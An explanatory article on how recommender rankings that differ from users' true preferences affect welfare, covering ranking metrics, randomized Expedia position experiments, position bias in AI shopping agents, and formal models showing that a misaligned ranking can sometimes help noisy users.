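# How recommendation rankings that depart from users' preferences affect their welfare

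## What does it mean for a ranking to depart from a user's preferences?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that ranks a large set of options and shows a user the top ones. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest films, online shops use them to sort search results, and social media companies use them to fill feeds. The user usually makes the final choice, but only from what appears on the screen, and many people look no further than the first few items. The ranking therefore affects what people watch, buy and read, and how well those choices serve them.

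The company that runs a recommender cannot observe how good each option would be for each user, so it ranks options by something it can measure, such as clicks, review scores or expected profit. The resulting order usually differs somewhere from the one the user would have chosen. Some of these differences harm the user, some make no difference to their welfare, and a few help.

A user's *true preference ordering* ranks the options by how good each one is for them, though what determines that order is disputed. The *proxy ranking* is the order the recommender uses. Its top k options form the *menu*, from which the user chooses. An *inversion* is a pair of options that the two rankings place in opposite orders. *Welfare* is the value to the user of the option they end up with, minus any time and effort spent searching for it. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar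 and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal model from these parts, in which an algorithm ranks a set of items and passes its top k to a person, who picks a favourite.

### What recommenders rank by

The most familiar proxy is *engagement*, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Developers train modern recommenders to predict this behaviour. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that this approach assumes behaviour is a useful stand-in for what users want, need or value. The social network X, for example, ranks posts in its feed by the predicted probability that the user will engage with them, according to a January 2026 report in the trade publication PPC Land.

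*Average ratings* measure how good an option was for the people who reviewed it. They reflect general quality but not the fit between one person and one item, which *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2025) calls the idiosyncratic part of value. The seller's *profit* margin can also affect the order. The travel company Expedia may place properties that pay it more commission above similar ones that pay less, according to its *How our sort order works*. Developers of language models use a *learned reward score* as their proxy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a scoring function that developers fit to people's judgements about which of two responses is better, and then use to steer the model.

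Real lists often mix these. According to Booking.com's *How we work* (2025), its default order depends mainly on click-through rate and bookings, both of which are affected by review scores. Commission is among the other factors. Customers can sort by review score instead, but that order also accounts for the number of reviews, so a hotel averaging 8.2 from 1,000 reviews can appear above one averaging 8.3 from five.

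A proxy can track something that matters to the user and still produce the wrong order. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) shows this for job recommendations. In its model, the value of recommending a job is the chance that the person applies, multiplied by the chance that an applicant gets the job and by the expected gain from getting it. Suppose a job seeker is equally likely to apply for two jobs. The first offers a 10% chance of success and a gain of 50, and the second offers a 50% chance and a gain of 8. The first job is the better recommendation (5 against 4, before multiplying by the chance of applying), but a ranking by hiring chance puts it second. Rankings by perceived attractiveness or application behaviour also fail because each captures only part of this product.

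A ranking can differ widely from the order a user would prefer. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults had curated to suit their stated preferences with a feed that maximised engagement. The curated feeds were less similar to the engagement feed than randomly ordered feeds were. This result concerns only the order of items, so it doesn't show how much the difference harms readers.

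### Order and value

An ordering shows which of two options is better, but not by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that any set of numbers that gives better options higher scores represents an ordering equally well. For example, a user who values four films at 10, 6, 5 and 0 has the same ordering as one who values them at 10, 9.9, 0.2 and 0.1. If both end up with their second-best film instead of their best, the first loses 4 points and the second 0.1.

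To capture such differences, we need a *cardinal* scale, on which the size of the gaps between numbers is meaningful. The classic way to build one is with lotteries. We set the best film at 10 and the worst at 0, and ask the user what chance of getting the best film, and otherwise the worst, would be exactly as attractive as getting the second film for certain. If the user answers 60%, the second film is at 6.

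Most recommenders and most voting systems never collect information on how much people value each option. Voting theorists use *distortion* to measure how much welfare can be lost as a result. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) defines it for utilities as the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the selected option, in the worst case over all values that fit the observed rankings. If the same measure is applied to a single user who receives their second-best option, the ratio has no upper limit, because the user's ranking is compatible with that option being worth almost nothing to them.

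Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing preferences, because each response wins half the time in both cases.

Calling a user's preferences an "ordering" also assumes that the user can compare any two options and that the comparisons never run in a circle. People sometimes violate both conditions. Being unable to compare some options is often harmless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone choosing among five objects who knows which one they prefer doesn't need to rank the other four.

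### Why counting inversions does not measure harm

The standard measure of disagreement between two rankings is the *Kendall tau distance*, which is simply the number of inversions. Number the options by the user's own order, so that option 1 is the best, and let σ(i) be the position of option i in the proxy ranking. The distance is then

K(σ) = the number of pairs i < j for which σ(i) > σ(j).

The number of pairs of options that the two orders rank differently is 0 when the orders agree and m(m − 1)/2 when one reverses the other, where m is the number of options. With four options, the maximum is 6.

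Suppose the recommender shows the top two films to the user who values four films at 10, 6, 5 and 0. The outcome depends on how the user chooses. A careful user always picks the best film shown, while a hasty user takes whichever comes first.

| Proxy order | Inversions | Menu | Careful user gets | Hasty user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0 | films 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 3, 2, 4) | 1 | films 1 and 3 | 10 | 10 |
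| (2, 1, 3, 4) | 1 | films 2 and 1 | 10 | 6 |
| (3, 2, 1, 4) | 3 | films 3 and 2 | 6 | 5 |
| (1, 4, 3, 2) | 3 | films 1 and 4 | 10 | 10 |

The orders (1, 3, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 3, 4) each contain one inversion. When films 2 and 3 are swapped, neither user loses any points. When films 1 and 2 are swapped, the hasty user loses 4 points, but the careful user loses nothing because they still find film 1 in second place. No single inversion can make the careful user worse off here, because two other films have to overtake film 1 before it drops off the menu. That happens in (3, 2, 1, 4), where the careful user loses 4 points and the hasty user loses 5. Neither user loses any points with (1, 4, 3, 2), even though it has just as many inversions.

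One fix is to give some inversions more weight than others. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) proposes versions of Kendall tau that weight each inversion by the importance of the two items, by their positions, or by how different the items are. The paper was motivated by web search, where swapping two near-duplicate results should hardly count.

Weighting each inverted pair of films by the gap in their values seems better, but it doesn't solve the problem. The orders (1, 3, 2, 4), (2, 1, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 1, 4) then score 1, 4 and 10, but (1, 4, 3, 2) scores 12, the highest of the four, even though it makes neither user worse off. The weights reflect how much worse film 4 is than films 2 and 3, but not that film 1 is on the menu, in first place, and that neither user will choose anything else.

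Comparing menus directly does no better. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) discusses a distance that is zero when two rankings have the same top k items and infinite otherwise. With k = 2, (2, 1, 3, 4) is at distance zero from the user's order and (1, 3, 2, 4) is infinitely far from it, even though the hasty user does better with the second. Chen and Jagadish advise choosing a distance according to which changes matter in the application. For welfare, that requires knowing what the options are worth, how long the menu is and how the user picks from it, none of which can be learned from the two rankings alone.

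### Wrong targets and random errors

So far the proxy order has been fixed. In practice, a recommender works from limited data and may produce a different list each time, so a departure from the user's order can arise in two ways. The recommender may aim at the wrong order, for instance because its designers told it to maximise clicks. Or it may aim at the right order and miss. Song and colleagues keep the two apart in their model, where a designer can change either the algorithm's target order or the amount of noise around it. They call a ranking *misaligned* only when the target itself differs from the user's order; an *aligned* ranking can still contain mistakes. (Users make mistakes too, and a *noisy user* is one who has a true preference ordering but sometimes misjudges which option stands higher in it.)

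The *Mallows model* is a common description of random error. It makes the probability of a ranking proportional to exp(−φd), where d is the Kendall tau distance from the target order and φ is an accuracy parameter. Each extra inversion therefore multiplies a ranking's probability by exp(−φ). If that factor is one half and the target is the user's own order of the four films, the recommender produces exactly that order in about 20% of lists and places film 1 in the top two in 80% of lists. The careful user then averages about 9.2 points and the hasty user 7.6.

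Another recommender aims at the wrong order, (2, 1, 3, 4), and produces it every time. The hasty user gets 6, which is worse than the 7.6 from the imprecise recommender that aims at the right order. The careful user gets 10, which is better than the 9.2 from that recommender. So a precise recommender with a slightly wrong target can serve a user better than an imprecise one with the right target, if the user can correct the mistake.

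The distinction also affects how to fix a recommender. More data reduces random error, but it only makes a recommender with the wrong target more consistent. The two problems are easy to confuse. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard reward learning treats conflicting judgements from different people as noisy readings of one shared truth. This works well enough on tasks where people largely agree, but where they want different things, the apparent noise in the data is a set of different target orders.

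### Harm compared with what?

A ranking harms a user if the user would have done better under some alternative. The two natural alternatives are choosing from an aligned ranking and choosing without a recommender.

A ranking can leave a user worse off than an aligned and error-free ranking would, but better off than having no recommendations. Suppose that without recommendations, the hasty user picks one of the four films at random. The average result is (10 + 6 + 5 + 0)/4 = 5.25 points. Under the order (2, 1, 3, 4), the same user gets 6 points, which is 4 less than with an aligned and error-free ranking and 0.75 more than with no recommendations. Under (3, 2, 1, 4), the user gets 5 points and would be better off without the recommender. A company may therefore be right that its users gain compared with having no recommendations, even if its ranking fails to give them most of the possible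 benefit.

Whether a menu helps the careful user depends on how much effort it takes to assess films. If assessing all four takes no effort, this user finds film 1 unaided and no menu can improve on that. Suppose instead that each film takes effort worth c points to assess, and that the user assesses every film on offer. Choosing alone then yields 10 − 4c. The bad menu from (3, 2, 1, 4) leaves out the best film but yields 6 − 2c, which is larger when c exceeds 2.

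Researchers use both baselines. Song and colleagues define *uplift* as every type of user doing better with the recommender than alone. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) likewise compares an engagement-based recommender of activities with "organic" choice, meaning what people would pick for themselves. When its model adds a filter that removes activities whose expected welfare falls below a threshold, users do best with a moderate threshold.

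In a model by Besbes and colleagues, each person's value for an item is a weighted sum of the item's general quality and its personal fit. They compare a public ranking by quality with both no information and personalised recommendations that reveal fit as well as quality. The public ranking ignores fit, so it departs from most people's own orders. When any number of people can choose the same item, as with films, the public ranking still raises average welfare above the no-information level, but it falls further behind personalised recommendations as tastes become more varied. When only one person can have each item, as with a holiday rental, the public ranking changes who gets the good items but does not raise average welfare. Personalised recommendations still raise it by matching people to items that suit them.

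## How does the cost of an error depend on its place in the list?

An error in a ranking harms a user only if it changes which option they end up with or how much effort they spend finding it. Whether it does depends on where the error falls in the list and how the user works through it. A user who takes the first decent option relies heavily on the top few places, while one who compares everything on the screen relies only on which options appear there.

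### Three ways of using a list

Suppose the same four films are worth 10, 6, 5 and 0 points to the user. A *satisficer* goes down the list and takes the first option that is good enough, which here means worth at least 5 points. Films 1, 2 and 3 all qualify, so the satisficer picks whichever is ranked highest. An error makes this user worse off only if it puts film 2 or film 3 above film 1. Putting film 4 at the top does no harm because the satisficer skips it. The order of the films below the chosen one doesn't matter either.

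The hasty user, who takes whatever comes first, is a satisficer who finds every film acceptable. (Errors at the top of a learned reward score matter for a similar reason, since training steers an AI system towards the highest-scoring outputs.) A more demanding user is safer. No reordering can harm a user who accepts only films worth more than 6 points, as long as they keep looking until they reach film 1.

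The careful user always picks the best option on a menu of k. If v(i) is the value of option i and σ(i) is again its position in the proxy ranking, this user gets

W = the largest v(i) for which σ(i) ≤ k.

As long as option 1 is on the menu, W equals v(1), regardless of the rest of the ranking. Option 1 drops off the menu only if at least k other options rank above it. With 100 options and a menu of ten, a ranking can contain 4,860 of the 4,950 possible inversions without reducing the careful user's welfare, but ten inversions are enough to reduce it if they push option 1 off the menu. The loss is then the gap between option 1's value and that of the best option left on the menu.

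The *reader* looks at one film at a time and pays for each look in time and effort. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, set out the standard rule for this kind of search, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. It gives each unread option a reservation value z, the level at which one more look would only just pay for itself:

c = E[max(u − z, 0)],

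where c is the cost of a look and u is the uncertain value of the option. The user stops when the best option found so far is worth more than the z of any unread option. Suppose that a look costs 1.2 points and that the reader believes the next film is equally likely to be worth 10, 6, 5 or 0, whatever came before. Then z is 5.6. The reader settles for a film worth 6, because another look would gain only 1 point on average, but goes past a film worth 5, where the average gain is 1.5.

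The table shows what each user gets from five orderings of the list, with the cost of looking subtracted for the reader. The careful user chooses between two items.

| Proxy order | Inversions | Satisficer | Careful user | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8.8 |
| (1, 4, 3, 2) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 8.8 |
| (2, 1, 3, 4) | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4.8 |
| (4, 1, 2, 3) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 7.6 |
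| (4, 3, 1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.4 |

Someone who reads down a list and stops at the first fairly good film does better with the ranking (4, 3, 1, 2), where 1 is the best film, than with (2, 1, 3, 4), even though the first has five of the six possible inversions and the second has one. The reader can reject a bad film at the top after a single look, but stops at a fairly good one and misses the best. For this reader, the most harmful error is often to rank a fairly good film above the best one.

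When looking takes effort, putting the products with the strongest general appeal first does not always maximise a consumer's welfare. In *Product Ranking on Online Platforms* (Derakhshan, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2022), a consumer reads down a list to build a shortlist, then learns how well each product on it suits them personally and picks the best. Ranking by general appeal can shorten that shortlist.

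### How ranking metrics count position

Engineers who evaluate rankings already treat the top of the list as more important than the bottom. Their most common tool is *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), which adds up the relevance of the options shown and gives less weight to lower positions:

DCG = Σ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to k,

where rel(i) is the relevance score of the option in position i. The weights are 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 0.43 for the fourth. If we use the films' values as relevance scores, the user's own order has a DCG of 10 + 3.79 + 2.5 + 0 = 16.29. Swapping the top two films lowers it to 14.81, a drop of 1.48. Swapping the bottom two lowers it to 15.94, a drop of 0.35.

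Part of that difference comes from the films and part from their positions. The loss from swapping two adjacent films is the gap in their values multiplied by the gap in their positions' weights. For each point by which the films' values differ, the loss is 0.369 when the swap is between positions 1 and 2, and 0.012, about a thirtieth as much, when it is between positions 9 and 10.

These weights imply how often users view each position. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, show that DCG correctly predicts the total reward from a list under certain assumptions. The chance that a user views an item must depend only on its position, and what the user gets from one item must not depend on the others. The usual discount also implies that everyone views the first item, 63% view the second, half view the third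 and 29% view the tenth. Jeunen and colleagues doubt that real viewing follows this curve and recommend estimating the viewing rates from data instead.

DCG suits a feed, where people consume many items and the value of each adds to the total. Jeunen and colleagues compared a week of daily DCG scores with users' actual engagement on a short-video platform. With an estimated viewing curve, the correlation for explicit signals such as likes in the main feed was 0.98 under the existing ranking and 0.91 under a new one. For implicit signals such as watching a video to the end, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.17, neither statistically significant. Opening a video took users out of the main feed, so what they watched there depended on the other items. All these correlations are with engagement, so they do not show whether DCG tracks welfare.

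Many papers divide each list's DCG by the highest score possible for that list, so that a perfect ranking always scores 1. This removes differences in how much value users could get from their lists. In an example adapted from Jeunen and colleagues, one user values items A and B at 1 and 0, and another values them at 1 and 2.5. A recommender that always shows A delivers an average value of 1, and one that always shows B delivers 1.25. After normalisation the first averages 0.7 and the second 0.5, so the recommender that delivers less value gets the higher score.

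Kendall tau, which counts inversions, also has top-weighted versions. One simple version weights each inversion by 1/r, where r is the position of the worse option, which is ranked above the better one. An inversion counts as 1 if the worse option is in first place and as a third if it is in third place. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's position weights belong to the same family. The choice of weights is not settled, and different weights can change which of two rankings scores as worse.

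Neither metric tracks what the three users lose compared with a perfect list:

| Proxy order | Drop in DCG | Top-weighted tau | Satisficer's loss | Careful user's loss | Reader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 3, 2) | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 3, 4) | 1.48 | 1.00 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (4, 1, 2, 3) | 4.82 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| (4, 3, 1, 2) | 5.55 | 4.00 | 5 | 5 | 2.4 |

By either metric, (4, 1, 2, 3) is about three times as bad as (2, 1, 3, 4), but the satisficer and the reader are much better off with (4, 1, 2, 3), and the careful user is indifferent between the two. Top-weighted tau even scores (1, 4, 3, 2) as worse than (2, 1, 3, 4), although (1, 4, 3, 2) harms nobody.

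Better weights would help measure the loss of the hasty user, for whom only the first position counts. They cannot do this for the careful user if each pair of films carries a fixed penalty. With a menu of two, this user loses nothing if only film 2 or only film 3 overtakes film 1, so both pairs would need a penalty of zero. But if both films overtake it, as in (2, 3, 1, 4), film 1 drops off the menu and the user loses 4 points, while the total penalty is still zero.

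### Measuring position effects

Raw click data cannot show which of these users real people resemble, because items near the top get more clicks partly because of their position and partly because the recommender put good items there. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a study of a platform for one-off jobs, the chance that a worker marked a job as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between position 1 and position 16. The platform did not randomise the order within its lists, so the study reports the drop as a descriptive pattern rather than as the effect of position.

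The cleanest way to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality is to shuffle the list, because a hotel's position is then unrelated to how good it is. Expedia did this for a share of its customers between November 2012 and June 2013, and *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses the resulting data. The sample covers 166,036 hotel searches. About two thirds of them showed hotels in Expedia's usual order, and the rest showed them in random order.

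Customers still clicked mostly near the top. They clicked on about 4% of the hotels in the shuffled lists. After adjusting for hotel and search characteristics, Ursu found that hotels in the first five positions were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than those in position 21 or below. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20.

Once a customer had clicked on a hotel in the shuffled lists, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the rate was roughly the same at the top of the list and far down. In Expedia's usual order, clicks near the top were more likely to end in a booking because the better hotels were higher up. Someone looking only at those lists could easily conclude, wrongly, that a higher position makes people like a hotel more.

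This pattern suggests that a low position makes customers less likely to look at a good hotel, but does not affect how they judge it once they look. Their behavior is closer to the reader's than to the hasty user's. The evidence on bookings is weaker than the evidence on clicks, though, because customers choose what to click on, and those who go far down the list may differ from those who don't. The data also leave out every search without a click and overrepresent searches that ended in a booking. Neither problem should much affect the comparison of clicks between positions, but the absolute rates may not apply to Expedia's customers in general.

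People might favour the top of a list because looking further takes effort, or because they expect the best options to be there. To distinguish these explanations, Ursu used advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which Expedia often placed in position 5. Such an advertisement moves the fifth hotel down to position 6 without changing its rank among the hotels. The hotel's click rate fell by about 2 percentage points, which Ursu attributes to effort. This assumes that customers form expectations from a hotel's rank among the hotels rather than its place on the page.

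Fong and colleagues tested the role of expectations directly. In their main experiment, 961 people chose repeatedly from lists of ten products. Each product had a visible bonus and a hidden one, and revealing the hidden bonus used up a point. One group saw lists that tended to put high hidden bonuses first. Another saw random lists, and a third saw random lists and knew they were random. Even the group that knew its lists were random clicked more near the top, which suggests that looking further down takes effort. Moving a product down one place reduced clicks on it as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. The figure was 0.55 in the group whose lists tended to put high hidden bonuses first, because those participants learned that products near the top were more likely to have them.

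In a follow-up experiment, participants first learned to trust the ranking, and then the researchers changed it without telling them. Some participants kept favouring the top for several rounds after the order became random. Others got a ranking that put the two worst products first. A model that treated all of the position effect as effort predicted that putting the worst products first would reduce consumers' welfare by 3.3%, while a model that let people learn predicted a loss of 0.84%. An error at the top therefore does most of its damage while users still trust the top, and less if it is so regular that they learn to skip it. This also makes the Expedia results harder to interpret, because customers there did not know that their lists were random.

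### When software reads the list

The newest position experiments test AI agents that choose for people. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and promotional labels. All three models they tested favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

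The researchers estimate that if Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, moving it to the middle of the top row would raise that about fivefold. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the page with a plain text list removed the bias. An update switched Gemini's bias from the bottom row to the top, so these figures may not hold for newer models.

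Allouah and colleagues do not measure welfare, since no product is the right one for a shopper with no stated requirements. But moving a product does not change its value. If moving it alone changes what the agent buys, then in at least one of the two layouts the agent did not buy the product it rates highest, unless it rates the two products it bought equally. A discount that always gives the most weight to position 1 would also misjudge these agents, because Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured position 3 in the text list.

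Position seems to matter less when AI search agents choose which documents to cite than it did for clicks in Expedia's shuffled lists, where its effect was clear. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), the citation rate fell by 42.3 percentage points between rank 1 and rank 5 in ordinary use. In replayed searches, the rate was only 7.9 points higher when a document appeared above its competitor instead of below it, and this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, swapping the two documents had an average effect of zero, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Larger moves may have larger effects, but the evidence on them is exploratory. The raw gap between ranks is therefore a poor guide to how position itself affects citations.

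### Putting a price on errors

Clicks and citations show that position affects behaviour, but not how much users lose as a result. To estimate that loss, economists fit a model of choice to the data and use people's responses to prices to convert it into money. The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates an average position effect of $1.92, which is roughly the money value of the extra effort a customer makes when a hotel is one place lower. The earlier dissertation version estimated $2.64. According to Ursu, previous studies that did not use randomly ordered lists produced estimates as high as $35.

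In the dissertation, Ursu also simulated ranking hotels by their estimated value to the customer and found a gain of $28.69 per customer, at least 40% of it from lower search costs. Much of the harm to users from a bad order may therefore be wasted effort rather than a worse hotel. *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2021) finds in the same Expedia data that cheaper and more desirable hotels gain the most from a high position, which limits how far rankings built for revenue depart from customers' interests.

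*Identifying Consumer-Welfare Changes when Online Search Platforms Change Their List* (Martin, 2020), a Bank of Canada working paper, also uses these data but estimates the value that customers get from their final choice, relative to booking nothing. This value was $104.81 per user with random lists and $113.65 with Expedia's own, a gain of $8.84. Martin then simulated removing the five most-booked hotels in the data from every list, whatever their position, and found an average loss of $20.51. Together, these hotels had about a fifth of all bookings.

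Both figures depend on strong assumptions. Martin assumes that customers consider every hotel on the first page and nothing beyond it, so the order within the page cannot matter and the entire $8.84 comes from getting better hotels onto that page. Ursu found that customers clicked far less on hotels near the bottom of the same pages, which contradicts Martin's assumption. The estimate also leaves out the effort that a good order saves, except where that effort affects the final choice. For both reasons, the true gain from Expedia's order could well be larger.

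The model also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a customer whatever they choose, and that prices are unrelated to the tastes and hotel qualities missing from the data. Martin kept only hotels with at least 50 bookings, which left 4,698 search lists, so the results provide little evidence about hotels with fewer bookings.

The $20.51 loss is an average over all users, including those who would not have booked any of the five hotels. The model predicts that about 17.5% of users would have chosen one of them, so the loss is roughly $117 per affected user, compared with an average room price of $129 a night. That seems like a lot for losing one hotel when others remain on the page. This is partly because the model assumes that each hotel's random appeal to a customer is independent of the others'. A close substitute therefore makes up for a missing favourite less often than it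 might in reality.

*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a field experiment that hid Amazon's own brands from shoppers on Amazon.com. The shoppers switched to products that were similar in most observable ways. They didn't search harder or become more likely to shop on other retail sites. If the substitutes were nearly as good, the shoppers lost little, like the user who values the two best films at 10 and 9.9 and loses a tenth of a point when the best one is missing from the menu.

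## Can a ranking that disagrees with the user serve them better than one that agrees?

Song and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants the best of three driving routes. Her true preference ordering is (1, 2, 3), and only route 1 has any value to her. She ranks the routes correctly nine times out of ten but otherwise swaps routes 1 and 2, so on her own she picks route 1 90% of the time. A navigation app that shows its top two routes doesn't help if it shares her true ordering, because it offers routes 1 and 2, the two she confuses. If the app instead ranks the routes (1, 3, 2), it offers routes 1 and 3. Alice never puts route 3 above route 1, so she picks route 1 every time.

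The careful user who chose between films could not have gained in this way, because they always recognise the best option on the menu. An aligned ranking without random errors already gives them everything a ranking can give. Alice is a noisy user, so the other options on the menu affect how likely she is to recognise the best one. A ranking that disagrees with her can make her more likely to recognise the best option without making the menu less likely to contain it.

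### The model

In Song and colleagues' model, the algorithm and the user each rank options with random error around a target order. Each time, the algorithm draws a ranking of m options centred on its target and shows the top k. The user independently draws a ranking centred on their true preference order and picks the shown option that ranks highest in it.

In the model, the user treats the menu as an unordered set, so an option's position has no effect. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the order of options biases real people, as the click experiments also found. Without this bias, the algorithm can affect the user only through which options it puts on the menu. Looking at options also doesn't reduce welfare, so welfare is just the value of the option chosen.

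The sharpest results concern *top-item recovery*, where only the user's best option has any value, as when only one candidate is suitable for a job. The order of the other options still matters because it determines how easily the user mistakes each of them for the best.

The results hold for any error distribution that meets two conditions. Putting a pair of options in the wrong order must make a ranking less likely, and the options' names must not affect its probability. The Mallows and Plackett-Luce models meet both conditions.

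### Two ways to describe a noisy user

The Mallows model can describe a user's errors as well as a recommender's, with φ now measuring the user's accuracy. For a ranking with d inversions,

P(ranking) = exp(−φd) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give it as a product, Z = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ, where

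Zᵢ = 1 + exp(−φ) + exp(−2φ) + … + exp(−(i − 1)φ).

(They use φ for the quantity written here as exp(−φ).)

The user puts option i first with probability exp(−(i − 1)φ) / Zₘ. With four options and φ = 1, a user choosing alone picks option 1 with probability 0.644, option 2 with 0.237, option 3 with 0.087 and option 4 with 0.032. About two thirds of this user's mistakes are picks of option 2. The user gets the whole order right 31% of the time.

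For a menu of two, we need the probability that the user ranks a better option i above a worse option j. If g = j − i + 1, it is

P(i above j) = g / (1 − exp(−φg)) − (g − 1) / (1 − exp(−φ(g − 1))).

This depends only on how far apart the two options are in the user's true ordering, and it rises with the distance.

The Plackett-Luce model starts from values instead of positions. The user perceives each option's value with a random error and ranks the options by perceived value. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of ranking the options in the order r₁, r₂, …, rₘ is

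P(r₁, r₂, …, rₘ) = the product, over j = 1 to m, of exp(v(rⱼ)/β) / [exp(v(rⱼ)/β) + … + exp(v(rₘ)/β)].

In other words, the user fills first place by drawing from all the options, with chances proportional to exp(v/β), then fills second place from those that remain, and so on. A larger β means a noisier user. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces the model to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, by which the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. On a menu of two, the user picks option 1 over option j with probability

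1 / (1 + exp(−(v(1) − v(j))/β)).

A Mallows user confuses options that are close in rank, even if their values are far apart, while a Plackett-Luce user confuses options that are close in value. If all the options below the top one are worth the same, a Plackett-Luce user can't distinguish them, and it makes no difference which of them the algorithm shows. The gains in top-item recovery therefore require a user who finds some worthless options more tempting than others.

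### A case with four options

This example again uses the Mallows user with φ = 1 and assumes that only option 1 has any value. The algorithm makes no random errors and shows two options.

| Options the user chooses from | Chance of picking option 1 |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.644 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.731 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.844 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.917 |

The pairwise formula gives the last three figures. For options 1 and 4, g is 4, so the probability is 4/(1 − e⁻⁴) − 3/(1 − e⁻³) = 4.0746 − 3.1572 = 0.9174. The aligned ranking (1, 2, 3, 4) produces the menu of options 1 and 2, which reduces the user's chance of a mistake from 36% to 27%. The misaligned ranking (1, 4, 3, 2), which has three inversions, produces the menu of options 1 and 4, which reduces that chance to 8%.

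The reason is that poor rivals are easier to reject. In the Mallows model, swapping options 1 and 2 in any ranking that has option 1 above option 2 adds exactly one inversion, so the odds that the user ranks this pair correctly are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

Exchanging options 1 and 4 can add more inversions. If they are next to each other, the exchange again adds one. If option 2 or option 3 is between them, that option ends up on the wrong side of both, so the exchange adds three inversions and the odds in favour of the correct order are about 20 to 1. If both are between them, the exchange adds five inversions and the odds are about 148 to 1. The odds are this high because a user has to misjudge several comparisons at once to rank the worst option well above the best.

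With ten options and the same φ, the user finds the best one 63% of the time when choosing alone and 99.9% of the time when choosing from a menu of options 1 and 10. The size of this gain depends heavily on the model. Boehmer and colleagues show that if φ stays fixed while the list grows, the share of pairs that a Mallows ranking puts in the wrong order falls towards zero, which doesn't happen in real rankings. They recommend adjusting φ to the length of the list.

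### What a single swap does

The four-option case involves one user and an algorithm that never errs. Song and colleagues prove a more general result, Lemma 1, about swapping two options in the algorithm's target. Suppose the user prefers option i to option j. Algorithm A ranks i above j, and algorithm B has the same target but with i and j swapped. Moving from A to B makes the user less likely to pick i and at least as likely to pick any other option.

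To prove this, we can sort the possible menus by whether they contain i and j. Menus with both or neither are equally likely under A and B, so they can't make the user's picks differ between the two. The remaining menus form pairs that differ only in whether they contain i or j.

Let A show the menu with i with probability a, and the matching menu with j with probability b. Since A ranks i higher, a is at least as large as b. Under B the two probabilities change places. Now consider some other option r that is on both menus. The user picks it with probability p from the menu with i and with probability q from the menu with j. Since i is the stronger rival, q is at least as large as p. Algorithm A leads the user to r with probability ap + bq, and B with probability bp + aq. The difference is

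(a − b)(q − p),

which is never negative. Adding up all the pairs of menus gives the result for r. The cases of i and j are simpler. The user can pick i only from the menu with i, which B shows less often, and can pick j only from the menu with j, which B shows more often.

We can check this with the Mallows user from the four-option case. We make the algorithm equally noisy, with φ = 1, and swap options 2 and 4 in its target, from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (1, 4, 3, 2). Before the swap, the most common menu was options 1 and 2, at 58.6% of all menus, while options 1 and 4 made up 7.9%. The swap exchanges these shares. The user picks option 1 over option 2 with probability 0.731 and over option 4 with probability 0.917, so the chance of picking option 1 rises by (0.586 − 0.079) × (0.917 − 0.731), or 9.4 percentage points. Option 3 gains 3.2 points, option 4 gains 6.0, and option 2 loses 18.6.

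The lemma is about probabilities, not welfare. Some of the lost probability goes to options better than i and some to worse ones, so the user benefits only if the gains from the better options outweigh the losses from the worse ones.

### Which swaps help and which harm

If G(r) is the increase in the user's chance of picking option r, the swap changes the user's expected welfare by

the sum, over all options r other than i, of G(r) × (v(r) − v(i)).

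Lemma 1 shows that G(r) is never negative, so the sign of each term depends only on whether r is worth more or less than i. Song and colleagues' Theorem 1 consists of the two cases in which all the terms have the same sign.

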